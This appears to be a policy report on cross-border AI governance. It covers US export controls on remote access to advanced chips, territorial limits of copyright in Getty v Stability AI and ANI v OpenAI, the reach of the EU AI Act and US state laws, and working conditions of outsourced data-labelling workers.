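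The main provision still concerns the chip. Anyone who sells, ships or transfers advanced chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, so Tencent's reported supplier in Japan has to comply, as would one in Malaysia.

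BIS set the limit at 12 million in *total processing performance*, or TPP, the score it uses to rate chips. The score for one chip is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chipmakers already count each multiplication and each addition separately in their published ratings, so the doubling is done. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the newer B200 at 2,250 trillion:

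- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so a data centre passes the limit with 758 chips.
- B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so a data centre passes the limit with 334 chips.

This is a low limit for a company that trains large models. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta total about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit, and 2,400 H100s in Malaysia would total 38 million. Under the diffusion rule, a single customer could have bought chips totalling 26.9 million a year without a licence. The new limit also applies to all covered customers combined, so ten Chinese companies each renting 80 H100s from one data centre would put that data centre over the limit.

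An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading its Chinese customers over several *linked data centres*, because BIS adds up their computing power. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as if they were one site, even if only a digital network connects them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

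Renting out chips that are already installed can also require a licence. Suppose a data centre in Johor bought 2,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence even though no chip has moved. The operator is responsible even if someone else imported the chips. Sellers now have to tell buyers about this requirement on delivery.

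A seller may also need a BIS licence if it has reason to know that the data centre rents to a company outside the listed countries that trains or helps to train AI models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. This covers a Chinese company that rents through a Singaporean intermediary. Read literally, it could also cover a European developer that rents chips in Malaysia and has one Chinese manufacturer among its model's many customers.

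### The transition, the five countries and the exclusions

Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions". This alone could be enough to make operators comply, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers to one that can.

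The separate licence requirement for likely smuggling routes covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. When BIS decides on an application from one of the five countries, it will consider how well that country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials.

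The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* described the result of the exclusion for American-owned buyers as a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep bringing chips into Singapore while local operators must apply for permission. The main provision still applies to the American companies, so Amazon would need a licence for a Singapore data centre that rented more than the limit to Chinese companies. Even so, the exclusion will probably increase the share of the region's computing power run by companies that Washington can order to stop.

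Two kinds of renting remain outside the main provision. One is renting for a *commercial recommender system*, which a shop or social media company uses only to rank, filter or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exclusion ends if anyone uses the system to generate new content.

The National Law Review commentary concludes that the rule also does not cover chips rented inside the United States, because a chip installed in Virginia, for example, has never been exported. Chinese companies could in principle respond by renting chips there. The Carnegie Endowment thought that they had mostly preferred third countries because US agencies find it easier to gather intelligence at home. If the rule did push them into American data centres, the US government would lose little, because it could see more of what they were doing and cut them off directly.

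### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS described the new control as a "logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave the agency the power to impose all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not enacted, so its officials seem to have thought they needed a new law.

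BIS has a stronger case for controlling new chips than installed ones. Export law has long let it block a sale because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and the 2022 controls already restricted chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. Blocking a sale to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies is a similar decision. Controlling a rental agreement between a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer, years after the chips arrived, is harder to justify as an export control. BIS can reply that its regulations already define a transfer within a country to include a change in how an item is used or who uses it. A judge would have to decide whether a new cloud customer is such a change, given that BIS used to advise that it did not regulate renting out computing power.

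In the introduction to the rule, BIS also wrote that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips delivered to Chinese companies. On this reading, a chip was "for" a Chinese company if that company was the real purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. A foreign operator that had relied on the agency's earlier advice could therefore have been breaking American law since 2023. BIS advised anyone who had broken the control to report themselves.

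The claim has some merit. If a Singaporean company builds a data centre with a single Chinese tenant, it is reasonable to say that it bought the chips for that tenant. But much of the evidence from the period weighs against the claim. The 2023 rule did not mention renting, and Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the remote access bill, told Congress that existing controls on physical goods did not apply to remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements "significant but contestable". BIS could also have published this reading at any time in three years if it had wanted operators to follow it.

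The old control, as now interpreted, and the new one also apply to different data centres. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 3,000 of them to Chinese companies, the old control does not apply because the Chinese share is only 30%, but the rented chips total 47 million TPP, well over the new limit of 12 million. If a small data centre rents 400 of its 500 H100s to one Chinese company, the 6 million TPP is under the new limit, but the old control applies because the Chinese company uses 80% of the capacity. The small operator may be more surprised, since it could see the 12 million limit and think it was safe.

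### How governments and companies responded

Singapore's government did not publicly contest the rule. Two ministries said the next day that they were studying it, talking to affected companies and discussing with American officials how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They also said Singapore does not condone companies using their ties to the country to break other countries' export laws. Allied governments had asked for similar access to Anthropic's models in June.

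Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about where servers were going, and it needed information from Supermicro, an American server maker. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that Supermicro gave very little help and that Singapore had told American officials of the difficulty, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The United States treats Singapore as a smuggling risk, but Singapore could not easily find out what had happened to servers sold through its own territory.

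Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, spoke more plainly: "We will comply." Malaysia had more to lose, since data centre and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. If disruption lasts six months and developers postpone a quarter of current construction, which is the bank CIMB's worst case, economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That would be a modest loss for the economy, but the effect on particular companies is serious. Shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during trading on the day after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reported.

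Malaysia is also writing American controls into its law. Its government plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the chips they import, but only chips that American export controls cover. It has promised to tell operators not to serve companies on the American blacklist. Operators have little guidance. The trade ministry said it would notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The 90 days began the day after the ministry's statement.

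BIS gave both governments a reason to cooperate. Vanguard reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. In Emerson's terms, Malaysia has a large stake in American chips and few alternatives, while the United States can sell them elsewhere, so it barely needs to state the threat.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction is weaker because in October 2025 it claimed a similar power over foreign goods containing Chinese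 rare earths. Its threat of countermeasures is still credible, because the rare earths measure helped persuade the United States to suspend one of its own controls.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggested that companies consider commenting to BIS on the limit and on the method of adding up linked sites. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

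### What customer checks can and cannot show

The rule depends on cloud companies finding out who their customers are. A chip seller needs a licence only if it knows about a prohibited use, so BIS wrote a test for whether it knows. The seller must get information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation until the seller resolves the doubt.

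A careful cloud company can learn a customer's legal name, directors and place of registration from company registers and identity documents, and see from bank details who pays. Its billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, which is all it needs to work out the TPP. These checks will catch a Chinese company that rents under its own name, as several apparently did while they thought it was legal. If a customer lies, investigators can later use its signed statement.

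Ownership is harder to establish when someone wants to hide it. The company in the Malaysian hard-drive case had reportedly set up a local firm with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A check of the Malaysian register would have found a Malaysian company. The operator would have had to learn who owned the offshore parent, and a small operator has no legal power to demand that information and little reason to turn away a paying customer.

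In *colocation*, Equinix's main business, customers run their own machines in the operator's building. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Straits Times in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Most operators had also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A colocation operator could tell the chip seller who rents the space, but it might have to ask the customer for everything else.

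Customer checks are also better at showing who is renting computing power than what they use it for. The exclusion for recommender systems depends on that use, but a billing record looks the same whether the customer is ranking videos or training a chatbot.

Even accurate checks can miss a customer that splits its rentals among providers. For example, a Chinese company could rent 300 H100s from each of five unconnected cloud companies in five countries. Each rental comes to 4.7 million TPP, so each provider can truthfully report that it is under the limit. The company would have 1,500 chips in total, nearly twice as many as the limit allows at one data centre. It could not easily train one large model on them, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but it could run finished models or many small experiments. Only someone who could see all five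 providers' records would notice, and BIS has not required cloud companies to pool them.

BIS will nevertheless learn more than it did before, because a chip seller must be able to show the agency the information a foreign data centre has about its customers. Information about businesses in Johor may therefore reach the US government without the warrant that the CLOUD Act requires for the contents of an account. In November, Malaysia's trade ministry was still collecting such information and had no details of the Chinese customers of the country's data centre operators.

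## Training or running models where the rules do not apply

A company that rents chips abroad may be avoiding the rules of the country that designed them. It can also avoid the rules of the country where it plans to sell. If that country's law covers only local training, the company can train the model elsewhere, then transfer it in as a file within minutes or serve customers from a foreign server.

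Google similarly scanned books in the United States, where courts accepted that the scanning was "fair use", and let readers in Europe search the results. According to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, this did not break European copyright law, because only the scanning could have broken it and that took place in the United States.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI in 2023. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability conceded that it had used at least some of them. It stored a copy of every image in the dataset on Amazon's cloud before training, and its chips made further temporary copies during training. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom,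 so the claim depended on where those machines were.

In 2023, Stability asked the court to throw out the claim. The judge thought the training had probably happened abroad but refused, because some of the company's staff worked in Britain and the evidence had gaps, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial in June 2025. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this to Stability's limited records, Getty's failure to follow up properly on the documents it obtained, and fairly convincing testimony that all the training ran on cloud servers outside the country. So no judge decided whether British law would have allowed the copying. Stability did not have to move its office to use servers abroad, and University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train abroad without British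 copyright law reaching them.

Getty fell back on the import ban in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which a business may not knowingly bring an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The ban stops a publisher from printing pirated books abroad and shipping them home. Getty argued that it also covered the weights of Stable Diffusion.

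In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of the argument. She held that an infringing copy can be a file stored in the cloud, and that downloading the model in Britain amounted to importing it. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point. In a 2004 case, a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second had qualified, but only while it held the data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph, so they did not qualify. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while an early version's weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. The experts agreed that such models can memorise some images, but Getty did not allege that this had happened to its own images.

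Stability also offered the model through DreamStudio, a website that ran on servers outside the United Kingdom. Getty accepted that no copy of the model entered the country that way, and the judge found that remote access could not break the import rule, whatever "infringing copy" meant. A developer worried about that rule could therefore serve British customers through a website hosted abroad instead of offering downloads.

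Getty did better with its trade mark claim, which the judge upheld in part. Some versions of the model had generated pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks for users in Britain. Running the model on foreign servers was no defence, because the law concerned what customers in Britain saw.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import rule in December 2025, writing in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the point. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), a ruling for Getty could mean that every generative model trained on unlicensed works infringes copyright when someone downloads it in Britain. But hosted models would stay outside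 the import rule. The appeal cannot settle whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim.

In July 2026 the Delhi High Court took a very different view of similar facts. The Indian news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its articles, and OpenAI replied that its servers were in the United States. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the court treated storage on those servers as the "terminal link" in a chain that began with collecting articles from India and ended with answers to Indian users. It reasoned that infringers could otherwise escape Indian law by moving the last step abroad. Mondaq's *Copyright Puts AI On Trial* notes that the finding is provisional. ANI did not get an injunction, because the court also thought that the training fell within an exception for research. OpenAI has challenged the territorial finding,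 and the court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December, according to Business Today's *OpenAI says Indian copyright law cannot govern overseas AI training*.

The Delhi reasoning lets a country's copyright law cover training done abroad, which was the obstacle in Getty. But if reading a public website is enough to begin a chain of infringement, a developer that trains on the whole web could fall under the copyright law of nearly every country at once. Requiring that the developer also sell its service in the country, as OpenAI does in India, would limit this.

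### Regulatory arbitrage

*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging an activity so that the lighter of two sets of rules applies to it, usually while still selling to customers under the stricter set. States encourage it when they adjust their rules to attract business, which is called *regulatory competition*. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018, and Singapore in 2021, to allow copying for computer analysis, which makes both countries more attractive places to train a model.

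Lancieri and colleagues describe a contest in three steps. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market or move the conduct abroad. If they move it, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law abroad, as Congress did with the CLOUD Act. The country that receives the business may resist, since it shares in the profits while others bear the harm. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light rules at the expense of other EU members.

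Companies can move production of digital products more easily than production of cars or cement, because customs officers cannot seize a service at the border. Lancieri and colleagues still consider evasion fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. Few countries have equipment suited to training, which also limits evasion. Stability may have trained abroad simply because Amazon's machines were there. Training abroad for that reason does not count as leakage, though the reason did not help the photographers.

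### Rules triggered by a sale

In a 2014 article on EU law, the legal scholar Joanne Scott distinguished two ways a law can affect conduct abroad. A rule is *extraterritorial* if it binds people who have no relevant link to the state's territory. It is a *territorial extension* if something on the territory, such as a sale, triggers it and the regulator then has to consider what happened elsewhere. The British import rule is a territorial extension, since it applies when an article arrives and depends on how the article was made. So is California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, which applies wherever the farm is. The US Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2023. A European law against training on European photographs would be extraterritorial if it covered foreign developers who never brought their models to Europe.

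The EU AI Act relies mainly on territorial extension. It applies to companies based anywhere in the world if they place an AI system or a *general-purpose model* (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market. Providing online access counts as placing it on the market, as does offering downloads, so a developer would not escape the Act by switching to a hosted service.

For AI systems, the Act goes further and covers foreign companies if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A hospital in Lisbon might send scans to a clinic in Morocco, which reads them with an AI system and returns a report. The report enters the EU even though the system never does. The link to the EU is weaker here because a clinic may not control where its reports end up. The Act's preamble narrows the rule to output intended for use in the EU.

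Since August 2025, companies bringing new general-purpose models to the EU market have had to document them, publish a summary of the training material and keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy has to respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. According to the AI Act's preamble, the obligation applies wherever the copying took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under weaker rules.

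Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, a policy of complying with it might require nothing of a developer that trains in Virginia. A court might well reject that reading, because foreign companies train most of the largest models and the duty would have little effect. But a preamble does not bind in the way an article does. Even under the stricter reading, developers owe the duty to the regulator, and the Act gives no claim for damages to a photographer whose opt-out a developer ignored.

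A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The regulator therefore has an address and documents in its own territory, but not necessarily any assets to seize. Developers that publish models under open licences are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

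### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on where the training took place, and the law does not expressly require the developer to have an office or customers in California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a similar test of size but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

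The table applies each test to a model that a foreign developer above the size thresholds has trained entirely abroad.

| Law | Local customers download it | Local customers use it on foreign servers | The developer uses it only abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| British copyright law, on the 2025 ruling | No infringement by training or importing | No infringement by training or importing | No infringement |
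| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered only if someone uses its output in the EU |
| SB 53 | Covered | Covered | Covered on a literal reading |
| RAISE Act | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

California probably could not enforce the literal reading. The US Constitution limits a state's power over conduct elsewhere, and California's courts presume that its statutes do not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant them to. The question matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. A law triggered only by sales would not cover those risks.

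Penalties also affect how far these laws reach in practice. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A foreign company with few assets in either place might be more willing to risk the SB 53 fine than the EU one.

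### Whether strict rules spread

Companies sometimes follow one market's rules everywhere. When the EU required phones to have USB-C charging sockets, Apple put them in every new iPhone, including those sold in countries with no such rule. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. Bradford argued that the effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce the rules, a preference for strict standards, targets that cannot move away, and products that are cheaper to make to a single standard.

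The EU has about 450 million people, a market large enough to give developers a reason to follow its rules. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It has not consistently supported strict rules, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A developer can move a training run to Virginia, but its European customers, such as hospitals, stay where they are, so rules on sales are harder to escape than rules on training.

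The single-standard condition holds for only part of the product. Developers choose training data and run many safety tests once for each model, and few could afford to train a second large model for Europe alone. A company that respects European opt-outs will therefore probably do so in the model it sells everywhere. Filters, labels and age checks are software around the model, so a company can easily vary them by country.

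Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmented AI rules with occasional cooperation, not a Brussels effect. They argue that governments now treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security and will not let a foreign regulator set the terms. This argument is persuasive about whether other governments will copy the AI Act, but less so about companies, which can publish the same safety documents everywhere without any government's agreement.

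### What a regulator can check

A regulator usually cannot inspect a foreign training run, and the run is over by the time the model is on sale. Tests of the finished model show how it behaves, but they seldom show which works the developer copied or how the developer handled patient records.

Proving where a model was trained can be difficult even when its developer is in the same country as the court. Stability was a British company under an English court's orders to disclose documents, and Getty still could not prove where the training had happened. Foley's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?* quotes a statement from Getty, which said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing one company and asked governments for stronger transparency rules.

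A regulator can make such records a condition of sale. The US Food and Drug Administration can refuse medicines from a foreign factory that turns its inspectors away, so factories let them in. The AI Act gives the Commission a milder version of this power. It can demand documents and access to a model, and order the developer to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission's template requires developers to list the most heavily used websites in their public summary of training material. Getty could have learned early on from such a list that its sites were a major source, though not which photographs Stability had copied. The Commission still relies on the company's own records, because nobody routinely visits the data centre to check them against the machines.

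Courts can avoid the question of where a model was trained or runs by judging its outputs. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A judge can compare an answer with a news article without knowing where the servers are. But a model can learn from a million articles without repeating any of them, so a rule about outputs does not cover most training.

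### Withheld products and complaints of overreach

A company can avoid a rule that applies only to products sold in a jurisdiction by not selling there. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple and Meta, which both held AI models back from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the terms gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use them directly. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

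Some of the withheld products arrived later. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American release, and Meta's assistant came to Europe at about the same time. Apple had blamed a competition law and Meta's delay was largely over privacy, so neither is good evidence of the AI Act's effects. Companies also have a reason to blame delays on rules they dislike. Meta allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with Llama 4, so the restriction mainly affected European developers.

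Other governments may object even when a rule has a clear territorial link. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for all emissions from flights that took off or landed in Europe, including those over other countries. The EU's highest court had upheld the charge because the flights used European airports. Congress then let the US government forbid American airlines to comply, and the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

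Governments and companies now make similar complaints about the regulation of technology. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country, and its secretary of state complained of "extraterritorial censorship". The same month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue American states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that such laws regulate beyond state borders. OpenAI made a similar argument in a filing in Delhi in November 2026, saying that the training claim "admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India".

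The best reply to the American complaint is Scott's distinction, because a developer that sells in Europe has chosen to do so and can avoid the conditions by leaving that market. The reply is weaker for the Moroccan clinic, which may not know where its report will end up. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the foreign direct product rule, which the United States applies to Taiwanese chip factories.

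But the EU's airline charge had a territorial link too, and it did not survive American opposition. The US government also has more leverage over AI than it had over aviation, because it could cut off access to American models in a dispute about European rules, as it did over a security concern in June 2026.

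## Data work done in other countries

To find out how a developer trained a model abroad, a regulator can write to the company that rented out the chips. The people who labelled the training data are harder to reach, because the developer may have contracted the work through several companies in different countries.

### One task, from developer to worker and back

Suppose a developer in California is building a model that describes what happens in videos, and needs people to label the contents of 100,000 short clips. It buys the work from a *vendor*, a company that sells data work to AI developers. Their contract sets the price, the deadline and the accuracy the developer expects, and usually names the law that will govern disputes, perhaps California's. The people who will label the clips are not parties to the contract.

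The vendor passes the clips to an outsourcing company in Nairobi, which may belong to the same group. Sama, for example, was based in San Francisco and hired its Nairobi staff through a Kenyan company. The outsourcing company hires a worker, often for a few months, and sets her wage within the price the developer has agreed to pay. Kenyan labour law applies to her contract. The developer's deadline and accuracy target largely determine her pace, and software times her as she works. A supervisor checks some of her labels, and the outsourcing company then returns the labelled clips. The file the developer receives does not include her hours or wage.

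Some vendors recruit workers through an online platform instead of an outsourcing company. The workers accept the platform's terms as independent contractors and earn a fee for each task, but only if the client approves the result.

| Link | Who signs | Who sets pay and pace | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to vendor | Both companies | The developer sets the price, deadline and accuracy | The law named in the contract |
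| Vendor to outsourcing company | Both companies, or two parts of one group | The vendor decides how much of the price to pass on | The law named in the contract |
| Outsourcing company to worker | The outsourcing company and the worker | The company sets the wage, and the client's targets drive the pace | Labour law where the worker lives |
| Platform to worker | The worker accepts the platform's terms | The client or platform sets a fee per task | Mostly the platform's terms, since minimum wage laws often exclude contractors |

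Little is public about how the companies divide the price. TechCabal's *Kenya's new law to hold BPO firms liable for employee claims* (2024) reports a claim by three Sama employees that they earned $2 an hour on work for which clients had proposed $12. If both figures are right, about a sixth of the price reached the worker, and the rest had to cover offices, managers, counselling and profit. Doubling the wage would cost another $2, or 17% of the price. Workers can ask only the outsourcing company for that money, which it may be unable to pay unless the client agrees to a higher price.

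Outsourcing companies and vendors are in a weak position to make demands of their clients. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, by Silva, reports a search of media reports, union statements and company publications for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. The search found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia used at least 30 data work companies between them, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. Amazon appeared to have 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete, because it rests on public information and three of the five had refused in 2025 to name the services they used. A single client can account for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. In Emerson's terms, the clients have many more alternatives than the vendors do.

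In 2024 Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen, which had been getting about 30% of its revenue from Google. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted more efficiency, and the timing alone does not prove that it ended the contract because of the pay rise. Workers can also lose a contract for reasons unrelated to them. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, another large vendor, and Google left, reportedly to keep its plans and data from a competitor. A month later Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told Silva that no evidence linked Meta's investment to its workers' earnings or opportunities.

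### Evidence on pay, targets and secrecy

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, puts the world total in the millions, including tens of thousands of content moderators in the Philippines. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on its Mechanical Turk platform, but one person can work on several platforms, and many who sign up may hardly work.

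Aapti combined published research with interviews and group consultations covering South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The participants were workers, organisers, researchers and journalists, many of whom campaign on the subject. The study is therefore good evidence that certain practices exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

One study found hourly wages of $1.50 to $2 in some cases. American contractors earned about $15 an hour for tasks that supported the development of ChatGPT, while Kenyans who did similar work for the same company earned less than $2. Workers in all three regions the study covered described contracts of under six months. Some Kenyan employers set contracts to expire just before workers would have qualified for regular benefits.

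Targets can matter as much as the basic wage. Some workers must be 98% or 99% accurate. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post reviews 960 posts in eight hours, and a 98% target allows 19 mistakes. Bonuses make up 50% to 70% of total pay in some workplaces, according to the labour rights group Equidem, cited by GIZ. If a worker earns $400 a month and 60% of that is bonus, missing the target would leave her with $160. When one member of a team falls short, some Philippine employers penalise the whole team, including by cancelling days off.

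Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, uses a more systematic method. It scores companies out of ten after desk research, interviews and surveys of workers, and interviews with managers. It has assessed four of the 30 companies on Silva's list, and all scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise. PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* gives Sama's score as three. Four companies are too few to represent the industry, and Scale AI called Fairwork's assessment "overly subjective in key areas". Appen said it had since raised its rates to at least the local minimum wage.

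Fairwork also surveyed crowdworkers in many countries. Workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and performed as well or better. This weakens the argument that conditions differ because the quality of the work differs.

Content moderators also face danger from the material they review. Former moderators in Nairobi described watching videos of child abuse and killings for hours without enough access to counsellors, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said it offered unlimited mental health support, and Meta has said its contractors must provide trained practitioners on site. Outsiders cannot easily check the workers' or the companies' accounts because employers make workers sign confidentiality agreements. People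 Aapti consulted said these agreements discouraged workers from talking even about their own health.

### What the developer's regulator cannot see

Companies rely on workers in one country to meet legal duties in another. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks from illegal content and to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. The European Commission can fine a platform that does too little. But if the moderators work in Manila, the Commission cannot interview them there without the Philippine government's consent, and it cannot protect those who speak to it from being fired. It would have good reason to interview them, since a moderator with a few seconds for each post is likely to miss some illegal content.

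African participants told Aapti that annotators often did not know what a dataset was for. An annotator who wanted to warn a regulator about careless work on a medical model might therefore not know that the model was medical or who was making it. Customers also learn little about the annotators. Amazon's cloud marketplace offers vendors that the company has screened for security and confidentiality, but Silva found no sign that it also screens them for working conditions.

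Moving data work into the jurisdiction that regulates the AI would not solve every problem. In January 2026, workers in Dublin who did AI training and other tasks for Meta through a contractor, Covalen, went on strike for better pay and union recognition. But EU labour law covered them, they could go to Irish courts, and an Irish inspector could have visited their office.

Sending the work abroad also puts users' privacy at risk. Meta sent some of the recordings from its Ray-Ban smart glasses to Sama in Nairobi for labelling. In February 2026 journalists in Sweden and Kenya reported that annotators had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. One annotator told the journalists that a man had left his glasses on the bedside table and his wife had then come in and changed her clothes, according to PressAfrik.

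Meta said that users agree to such processing and that it filters the material, for instance by blurring faces. Britain's data protection regulator expressed concern, and Kenya's data authorities began to look into the matter. American users sued, and *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that in September their lawyers added a claim on behalf of bystanders whom the glasses had filmed. European and British privacy law already covered Meta's treatment of its users' data, but the useful evidence was what people in Nairobi remembered, and they had promised not to talk.

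Meta paused its work with Sama and then ended the contract, saying that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any specific failing. In April 2026, Sama issued layoff notices to 1,108 people. Meta has not responded directly to the suggestion that it left because workers had spoken to the press, but some of their colleagues believed this and blamed them for the lost jobs. The layoffs and the blame give other annotators a strong reason to keep quiet if they see something alarming.

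Employers can also be wrong about who is doing their remote work. The best-documented cases involve North Koreans, whom US sanctions bar American companies from employing. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies using stolen identities. The scheme brought in over $17 million. A month earlier the US Justice Department described a similar scheme in which someone abroad took export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

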